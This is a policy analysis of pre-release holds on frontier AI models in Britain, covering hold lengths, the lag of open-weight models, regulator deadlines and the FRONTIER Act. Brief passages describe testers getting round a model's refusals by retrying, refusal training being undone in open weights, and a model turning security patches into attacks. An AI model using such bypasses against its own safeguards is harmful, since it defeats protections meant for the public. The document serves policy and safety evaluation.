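| National security, all periods without agreement | 147 | 210% | 96% |
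| Merger, phase 2 without extension | 168 | 240% | 110% |

If Britain held every flagship from the day it launched abroad, these percentages would also equal the average number of models British customers were behind. At 80%, they would be one model behind four-fifths of the time, and at 240% they would always be two or three behind.

If a UK regulator had held each Anthropic model for the FCA's 84 days from its actual launch date, British customers would have received Fable 5 on 1 September, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 elsewhere, and Fable 5.1 on 24 November, 15 days after Fable 5.2 came out. The wait would also have cost them money, because Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in the price of reusing information the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

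OpenAI released models faster still before this spring. Based on release dates from the research group Epoch AI, the median gap between OpenAI's main models was 49 days from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about 66 days without GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Even phase 1 of a merger review is longer than 49 days.

A longer hold would also add to the regulator's work, because more reviews would be open at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched ten flagship models in the 215 days to 17 November, about one every 24 days. At that rate, a 30-day hold would keep one or two reviews open at any time, an 84-day hold three or four, and a 168-day hold seven. The same few specialists would probably have to work on all of them.

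Developers could shorten the wait by filing an unfinished version several weeks before they planned to launch.

A long hold can be justified despite the disadvantage of falling behind. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, falling two models behind would be a small disadvantage by comparison. The regulator has to weigh that disadvantage against what the testers are likely to find in the extra time.

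### When another day of testing is worth the delay

A hold is worth another day as long as the harm that the day's testing should avert is greater than the cost of the delay. A simple formula for this needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw that the developer could fix.
- H is the harm averted by finding that flaw before release.
- c is the cost of each day of delay.
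- T is the characteristic testing time, in days. If the flaw exists, the chance that testers have found it by day t is 1 − exp(−t/T), which is 63% when t equals T.

Testers find the easy flaws first, so each day is worth less than the one before. On day t, testing averts expected harm at a rate of (pH/T) × exp(−t/T) a day. The hold should end when that rate has fallen to c, which happens at:

Best length = T × ln(pH/(cT))

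ln is the natural logarithm. If pH is no more than cT, even the first day costs more than it prevents, so the best length is zero.

The ratio pH/c is the longest delay, in days, worth accepting in exchange for certainty that the flaw would do no harm. If T is 10 days and pH/c is 100 days, the best hold is 10 × ln(10), or 23 days, by which time testers have a 90% chance of having found the flaw if there is one. If pH/c is only 20 days, the best hold is 10 × ln(2), or seven days, and the chance is 50%. Even in the first case, holding the model for the full 100 days would be too long, because testers would find very little for most of that time.

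These inputs are illustrative. The table shows the best length in days for other values.

| Characteristic testing time | pH/c = 20 days | pH/c = 100 days | pH/c = 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| 10 days | 7 | 23 | 39 |
| 20 days | 0 | 32 | 64 |
| 40 days | 0 | 37 | 101 |

The justifiable length of a hold depends only modestly on the expected harm when testing is fast. With T at 10 days, a fivefold increase in the expected harm adds only 16 days to the hold. This is helpful because estimates of the harm from an unreleased model could easily be wrong by a factor of five or more. Slower testing makes the length more sensitive to the harm, and with T at 40 days the same increase adds 64 days.

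Slow testing can justify a longer hold or none at all. If the expected harm is modest and tests take weeks to find anything, the regulator does better to allow release and keep testing afterwards. Whatever the speed of the tests, the best hold is never longer than about 37% of pH/c. Even at the most favourable testing speed, an 84-day hold therefore needs a pH/c of at least 228 days, and a 168-day hold at least 457. With T at 10 days, an 84-day hold needs an expected harm equal to the cost of about 120 years of delay.

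T is the easiest input to estimate, because testers can record how long they take to find each flaw. Automated tests finish in hours or days, and a human trial might need two weeks after the developer hands over the model. Values between 5 and 20 days therefore seem reasonable for now, though they may rise as testers have to set models longer tasks. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief window before launch, which is the best evidence on p and suggests that serious flaws are not rare.

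Human trials produce results only at the end. If the sessions and marking take 14 days, a 10-day hold would end before there are any results. A regulator should therefore choose the tests first and end the hold when the last worthwhile one finishes, instead of using the formula to set the exact number of days.

The developer also needs time to repair what the testers find. OpenAI spent several weeks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. Suppose a repair takes 20 days. With a 10% chance of a flaw and pH/c at 100 days, the best hold is still about 23 days. But if the chance is 50% and pH/c is 20 days, the flaw would do harm worth only 40 days of delay, and the repair alone would take 20, so the best hold falls from seven days to zero. Low-stakes flaws are often better repaired after release, if the developer can still change the model.

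### Hosted models and published weights

H, the harm that a hold averts, is larger when the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the files that make up the model) than when it plans to host the model, because it can still withdraw or repair a model on its own servers.

Testers can keep looking for flaws in a hosted model after its release, and the developer can act as soon as they find one. Holding back a hosted model therefore averts only the harm that a flaw would have caused before testers found it. For example, the expected harm from a possible flaw, allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist, might be twice the cost of delay for each day the model is on sale. If testers take ten days on average to find a flaw (T = 10 days), then pH/c, the expected harm before discovery divided by the daily cost of delay, is 2 × 10, or 20 days. The best hold is then about seven days.

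Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights and people go on misusing the same flaw for 180 days, until something better replaces the model. The daily harm is the same, but pH/c is now 2 × 180, or 360 days, and the best hold is 36 days. The extra 29 days depend only on T and how long the misuse lasts, not on how bad the flaw is.

This calculation is slightly too favourable to hosted models, because withdrawing a model can be slow and does not affect software that an attacker has already written with its help.

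Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to say what counts as fixable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can no longer monitor use, ban users or improve safeguards once anyone can run the model privately. Users can often undo refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by trying a few more times. If a model intended for open release has a dangerous skill, the only reliable fix may be to keep its weights private. A hold would then help only if the regulator or the developer is prepared to reach that conclusion.

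Some developers already release models in two steps, first selling access and later publishing the weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In July it released Kimi K3 the same way, with the weights following ten days later. AISI planned to test K3 after the weights came out, when its findings could no longer affect their release.

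A law could put a separate hold on each step, say a week for the hosted version and five weeks for the weights. Testers and ordinary users would then be looking for flaws during most of the longer hold. People would also lose less from each day of that hold, because they could already use the model on the developer's servers. Halving that daily loss, c, adds seven days to the best hold when T is 10.

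Hosted access is not a full substitute, though. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Customers such as some hospitals, which can't send their data to an outside company, would also have to wait for the weights.

### The open-weight ceiling

A hold loses most of its value once people can download a comparable model from someone else. Attackers then don't need the model under review, but ordinary customers still have to wait for it. The longest justifiable hold is therefore roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

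*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the overall lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 93 days on 3 December. It counts from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was 1 September, when Fable 5.1 launched. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

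Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Three months is therefore probably near the low end for general ability.

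For many of the worst scenarios, the lag that matters is how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag can be shorter for hacking than for other skills. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that the June model GLM-5.2 matched a February model on hacking and a December one overall.

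| Hold | Days | Compared with a 93-day general lag | Compared with a 180-day hacking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, example above | 7 | 8% | 4% |
| Published weights, example above | 36 | 39% | 20% |
| FCA, change in control | 84 | 90% | 47% |
| National security, all periods without agreement | 147 | 158% | 82% |
| Merger, phase 2 without extension | 168 | 181% | 93% |

The ceiling would rarely decide the length of a hold, because the best lengths in the examples are well below it. But it rules out the longest UK periods for general risks and is a reason to cap clock stops. The national security review in the drone sensor example took about 28 weeks, longer than either lag.

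The ceiling can also be zero. When Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available to download for almost four weeks. A hold on Ergo's weights could still have caught a weakness peculiar to that model, but it would not have kept any general ability from the public. A hold would do the most good for the leading open-weight models, and in December the leader came from a Chinese developer that a British regulator would struggle to reach.

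A closed rival of similar capability, by contrast, strengthens the case for a hold. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the regulator were holding one of these models, ordinary customers could switch to its rival, so the delay would harm them less. An attacker might gain much less from switching if the rival's safeguards worked. The developer of the held model would still lose customers.

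Uren (2026) took the ceiling argument much further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Uren argued in June that open-weight models had advanced too far for such limits to matter. This is overstated for a hold of a few weeks, because a lag of several months leaves plenty of time for testing. AISI also cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Uren's argument is much stronger against trying to restrict a skill permanently.

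AISI describes the same lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. A 56-day hold that kept the newest closed model from British defenders would use up more than a quarter of a six-month or seven-month window.

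The regulator could avoid most of this damage by letting approved security teams use the model during the review, much as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. It would have to vet the teams carefully, but the exception would reduce c without giving attackers general access.

### When only Britain waits

A British regulator could stop a developer from selling a model in Britain, but people elsewhere could still use it, including people who want to attack British hospitals or banks. British customers would bear nearly all the losses from the delay, and much of the harm would happen anyway.

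Suppose that a British hold prevents only a fifth of the harm that a worldwide hold would, while British customers lose as much. If pH/c is 100 days for a worldwide hold, it is 20 days for the British one. With T at 10 days, the best length drops from 23 days to seven. If the British hold prevented a tenth of the harm, pH/c would equal T and the best length would be zero.

How much harm a hold in one country prevents depends on the danger. It prevents harm that reaches people through the product they use, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a service that generates sexualised images of real people. It does very little about hacking, or about weapons advice given to someone in another country. People who ask for testing before release usually have hacking and weapons in mind, so the best-known reasons for a hold apply least well to one imposed only in the UK.

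The calculation changes if the developer repairs the model everywhere, because that also protects Britain from attacks with the unrepaired version. When British testers find a jailbreak, the developer will normally want to fix it for all customers. But if the developer has already launched in the United States, attackers have had the flawed model since then. The hold averts harm from abroad only if the developer delays its other launches too, and British law could not require that.

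This also explains why several countries might prefer a shared timetable. If Britain, the United States and the EU all held a model for the same three weeks, each would get most of the safety benefit from that one delay. If they ran their reviews one after another, developers would wait nine weeks and attackers could use the model after the first three. Agreeing on dates would matter at least as much as agreeing on tests. A court reviewing a hold might also ask whether it was proportionate to keep a product from British customers when doing so barely reduced the risk.

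### Would developers skip Britain?

Reynolds fears that a law could leave Britain without access to frontier models, and Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both arguments depend on a prediction about how companies would behave.

The best available evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States.

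The researchers found 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Most of these 56 concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. Models that handled images, audio or video were affected more than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Meta was the most cautious company, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU.

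These delays rarely affected the leading models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, companies delayed no public releases in either market.

John Lidiard, one of the researchers, nevertheless urged policymakers to consider delays in access when they design AI rules, in a statement quoted in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. The advice is reasonable, but the study can't show how much delay a hold would cause. Britain had no hold during those eight years, so the 7% reflects companies' caution about other laws. The researchers had to work out the reasons from public sources, and a company whose product isn't ready may blame a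 regulator. The data also end before August 2026, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable. A follow-up covering the next year or two would be much more informative about a hold.

The comparison between Britain and the EU is more useful. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, yet companies delayed fewer releases in Britain. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, companies were responding largely to uncertainty. A short hold with a fixed end and clear filing rules might deter fewer of them than a vague duty with no deadline, although nobody has tested this.

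The decision also depends on how long the hold lasts. If a developer releases a new flagship every 70 days, a 21-day hold would leave it 49 days to sell its newest model in Britain before the next one came out, and a 56-day hold would leave 14. A developer facing the longer hold might reasonably skip that model in Britain and file the next one instead. With the shorter hold, staying out of Britain would lose it a lot of sales. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against a hold modelled on merger control than against one of a few weeks.

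Developers may care about more than British sales. Filing would mean giving outsiders an unreleased model, which might leak. A company might also refuse to wait for Britain because it expected other countries to copy the rule and run their own reviews at different times. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, but Britain has less influence over an American company.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much risk of losing a model is acceptable. In the example with pH/c at 100 days, the 23-day hold averts expected harm equivalent to 90 days of delay, a net benefit of 67 days. In the example with pH/c at 20 days, the seven-day hold averts expected harm equivalent to ten days of delay, a net benefit of only three. Suppose a developer that skips Britain leaves customers without its newest model for 70 days, and the threat from abroad stays the same. The 23-day hold is then worthwhile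 if the chance of the developer skipping Britain is anything up to just under 50%, but the seven-day hold stops being worthwhile at about 4%.

A short routine hold on every flagship model could easily do more harm than good. A longer hold is easier to defend if the regulator uses it only when early tests or the developer's own results suggest a serious danger. A regulator with early access could often decide before the planned launch whether to impose one.

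The risk is worse if AISI loses its early access, as officials fear. A developer that left the British market might also stop sharing models with British testers, and attackers abroad could then use a model that nobody in the British government had examined. But Britain could lose access to models even without a law. GovAI suggests that American national security restrictions may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. When the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, British customers lost it for 19 days, about as long as the best hold in the higher-stakes example.

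## What should happen if an AI regulator runs out of time?

For most frontier models, the hold should lapse when the deadline passes, which ends the wait without approving the model. A lapse works worst for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards, so those models need a longer review. The rules on starting and stopping the clock matter at least as much as what happens at the deadline, because a regulator that controls when the clock starts and stops can avoid its deadline altogether.

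### Five possible defaults

Deemed approval puts the most pressure on a regulator to decide on time. The FCA, which faces it on changes in control, is almost never late. A developer would also know the last day on which the regulator could stop it, and could plan its launch around that date. But if time ran out, a half-tested model would be released with official clearance, which the developer could cite to customers and perhaps to a court after an accident. Parliament could let the regulator act later and give the developer no protection from lawsuits, but the approval would then have no legal weight, and it would be misleading to call it anything other than a lapse.

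Deemed refusal protects the public best when a release cannot be undone, because the model stays private until somebody has examined it. But the regulator can block a release by doing nothing, and the developer's appeal could outlast the model's commercial life. If a 21-day hold ended in refusal and the appeal took seven weeks, the tribunal would rule 70 days after the review began, about when a fast developer's next flagship was due. A specialist tribunal could work faster, but with no findings to review, it would have to test the model itself, probably with the same scarce experts who had not finished in time.

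A lapse fits the facts better, since nobody has either cleared the model or found enough to stop it. Critics can reply that a power to act later is hard to use. When the US Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports. A regulator might well hesitate to do that to thousands of businesses. Parliament could reduce the disruption by requiring reasons and fair notice, and by letting the regulator restrict one feature instead of the whole model, though these measures would not help once the model's weights are public.

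Automatic referral would pass the decision to a minister, who answers to Parliament and can weigh matters outside the testers' remit, such as whether the model could help hospitals resist a wave of cyberattacks. But the minister would have no better evidence than the testers, and more reason to listen to a company planning to build a data centre in Britain. Requiring the minister to publish the testers' advice would discourage favouritism. Ministers can miss deadlines too, so the statute would still need a rule for that case.

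If the regulator needed a court's approval to extend the hold, it would have to explain to someone independent why it needed longer. Police in England and Wales face a similar rule under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They need a magistrate's warrant to hold a suspect without charge for more than 36 hours, and must charge or release the suspect after 96. A judge reviewing an AI hold would have to decide only whether the testers had found something specific and had used their time properly, not whether the model was safe. That should answer the objection that judges know little about AI and a full hearing could take months. The hold would have to continue until the ruling, or the developer could release the model before the hearing. The judge would therefore need a deadline too.

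Referral and court extension therefore only postpone the choice. Parliament would still have to decide whether approval, refusal or lapse follows when the extra time runs out.

### What published proposals do about time

The most detailed rules are in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would not routinely hold back new models. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, but could do so on the day of release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which roughly means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

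The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The order also ends seven days after the hearing decision, so a developer can shorten it by applying quickly. If the developer applies on day 2 and the Secretary decides on day 32, the order ends on day 39.

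The Secretary could keep the model off the market only by replacing the provisional order with a final one before the provisional order lapsed. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Even without a renewal, the two orders together could last 135 days, nearly twice the usual gap between flagship releases at OpenAI or Anthropic.

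If the Secretary does not issue a decision on the hearing, the provisional order ends on day 45. The Secretary then cannot make a final order, or issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. The Secretary also bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order early, the Secretary must answer within 14 days, but the bill sets no consequence for a late answer, so the order stays in force. A court could not review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds.

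Under Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress and Politico published on 16 October, the government would have to win in court before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and threaten harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) identifies the court as the US District Court for the District of Columbia. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider the harm that blocking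 the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The only time limit in these accounts is for outside evaluators, who must report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The accounts mention no deadline for the judge. If a judge took three weeks to decide, the default would be release, and the developer could sell the model during that time unless the court made a temporary order. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments, which sounds like a broader power.

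Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court route in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but also wanted a safeguard against abuse of the power. Mowshowitz replied that the model should be taken down before the argument begins, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He added that American workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notice. For a hosted model, a few days of argument before a block might do limited damage. For published weights, Mowshowitz is clearly right, because the weights would already be public before the hearing.

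British proposals are much vaguer about time. In June a member of the House of Lords asked ministers to give AISI statutory power to delay or prevent a launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer said that AISI had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards before its release, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. A UK Parliament petition, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, calls for AISI to evaluate models before release and block those that pose a threat. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

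The peer's question, the petition and ControlAI's outline of the regulator's authority contain neither a time limit nor a default outcome. The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in British law do not include the lack of a deadline. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an American bill that would give the Energy Department 90 days to launch an evaluation programme, but that deadline would not apply to reviewing a model.

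### Four difficult cases

The table shows how each default would cope if developers or the regulator behaved awkwardly.

| Default | Three developers file in one week | The developer answers slowly | The developer changes the model mid-review | The regulator calls every filing incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | A half-tested model gets clearance | The developer gains unless the clock stops | The approval may cover a version nobody tested | The default never applies |
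| Deemed refusal | A developer loses out because the regulator is busy | The developer hurts itself | The appeal may concern an old version | The developer has nothing to appeal against |
| Lapse | The regulator goes on testing after release | The developer gains a little unless the clock stops | Later powers can cover whatever is on sale | The hold never ends |
| Referral to a minister | The minister gets unfinished files | The developer may prefer the minister to the testers | The minister must work out which version is at issue | The case never reaches the minister |
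| Court extension | The judge must decide whether being busy is a good reason | The judge can hold the delay against the developer | The judge can allow days for retesting | The case never reaches the court |

Developers are likely to file at the same time, given that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart. Suppose a third developer had filed that week, a thorough review took 40 specialist-weeks, and the regulator had 30 specialists free. Three reviews would need 120 specialist-weeks, but a three-week limit would provide only 90. The regulator could finish reviewing the two models that concerned it most and do a quarter of the work on the third. If the third hold lapsed, the testers could finish that review after the model's release. Deemed refusal would instead keep the model off the market because of a staff shortage, even if it was harmless.

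A regulator should not get extra time because it is busy, or the government would have little reason to hire enough testers. This rule would only work if Parliament paid for the testers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many duties that the American bill gives a new office, with the rules due within 180 days.

The review clock should stop when a developer is slow to answer the regulator, because fines may not be enough to prevent delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have 14 days to respond to an evaluator's report, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The bill defines those developers as having revenue above $5 billion over three years, an average of at least $4.6 million a day. A company might willingly pay the fine to keep an embarrassing test result out of a review until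 the deadline passed. It would be less willing to accept a clock stop, which would delay its launch.

If a developer changes its model mid-review, a sensible rule would give the testers a few days to check a repair they had asked for, but restart the review if the developer swapped in a retrained model unprompted. Restarting the clock after every change would punish developers for fixing problems, while ignoring changes would let them submit a cautious version and then release a different one. The FRONTIER Act deals with evasion more broadly. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an emergency order also covers any version made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original. It also covers later models trained largely on the original's outputs, which could include the same company's next flagship.

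None of the five defaults helps if the regulator calls every filing incomplete, because the clock never starts. Yet this is how Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market. The regulator should treat missing evidence differently from unconvincing evidence. A filing without the developer's test results is incomplete, but if the results are included and are poor, the regulator should start the clock, then object or ask for an extension.

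### What should start and stop the clock

The clock should start once testers have access to the model and a short set of documents specified in advance by regulation. These might include the developer's test results, the safeguards planned for release and whether the developer will publish the weights. Testers would need a near-final version, with and without its safeguards, so that they could tell a safe model from a dangerous one with a good filter. The regulator would have two working days to name anything missing, or the filing would count as complete. After that, it could object only about items it had already named, and the developer could ask a judge to settle the dispute from written submissions.

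Two days is too short to judge the quality of the results, but the regulator would only be checking that they were there.

The regulator should be able to stop the clock when the developer is late with a written answer, but not to give its own staff more time to read. The clock should also stop on any day when testers cannot use the model, whether because of a server failure, a limit on queries or a suspended account. This should apply even when the developer's cloud provider is at fault, because only the developer can choose a better one.

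Stopped time needs a cap, as the British national security reviews show. But a cap alone would reward a developer that withheld access until the cap was reached, because the clock would restart while the regulator still had nothing to test. If the developer is still at fault at that point, the filing should count as withdrawn, and the developer would have to file again before releasing the model. A similar rule already applies to clinical trial sponsors who don't reply in time.

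### An illustrative timetable

The timetable below is an illustration. The lengths of its periods follow from the earlier estimates of the best hold and are just as uncertain. The dates assume that a developer files on Monday 1 February 2027.

| Stage | Working days | What the regulator needs | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the filing | 2 | Nothing; silence makes the filing complete | 3 February |
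| First period | 5 | A complete filing and working access | 10 February |
| Extension | 10 | A reasonable belief, with written reasons, that the model has a specific serious flaw | 24 February |
| Further extension | 10 | Proof that release would more likely than not cause serious harm, and the developer's consent or a court order | 10 March |
| Clock stop, once only | Up to 5 | A late answer or lost access | 17 March |
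| Total cap after the check | 30 | | 17 March |

The hold lapses at the end of any stage if the regulator has not met the test for the next one, and by 17 March at the latest. Before then the regulator can clear the model or prohibit its release, with published reasons and a right of appeal. Days that a judge spends considering an extension count towards the cap of ten, so a slow court cannot prolong the hold beyond it. A developer might also get compensation if the hold had no reasonable basis.

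Most hosted models would be free to launch after the first week. The longest stage would mainly matter for published weights.

After a lapse, the regulator could still restrict the model if new evidence showed a serious danger. The FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order unless the facts are different. That rule would be too strict here, because the regulator may have run out of time to analyse the facts it had. A test finished after the deadline should count as new evidence.

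People who want approval before any release would object most to the lapse. Failing to find a flaw in six weeks proves little. The most capable models are probably also the hardest to test, so under a lapse the models that most need examining would be released unexamined. If a mistake could be permanent, as Mowshowitz fears, the power to act later might be useless. This argument is strong, and it probably justifies deemed refusal where testers have already found a serious flaw in a model and the developer plans to publish its weights. Deemed refusal is harder to justify as a rule for every model because there is no agreed standard of proof. If nobody can say what evidence would prove a model safe, requiring developers to prove it amounts to a ban.

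Opponents of any hold would object to the first week because it would apply to every flagship model, including those with nothing wrong. British customers would wait while attackers abroad used the model. When the stakes are low, even a small chance that the developer will skip Britain outweighs the benefit of a week's hold. Opponents also distrust how governments use such powers. After the Fable 5 episode, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer wrote that unexplained interventions would "make companies slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. A critic whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* argued that pre-approval would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators. A laboratory with 30 staff would find it harder than OpenAI to spare people to answer the testers' questions.

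Fixed dates and written reasons would address the complaint about arbitrary power, but not the complaint about waiting. A developer could avoid the wait by filing a week before its planned launch, but a developer racing a rival may not have a near-final model that early. Parliament could instead drop the automatic first week and hold back only models with alarming early test results. That would remove most of the delay, but the regulator would depend on developers to let it run those tests.
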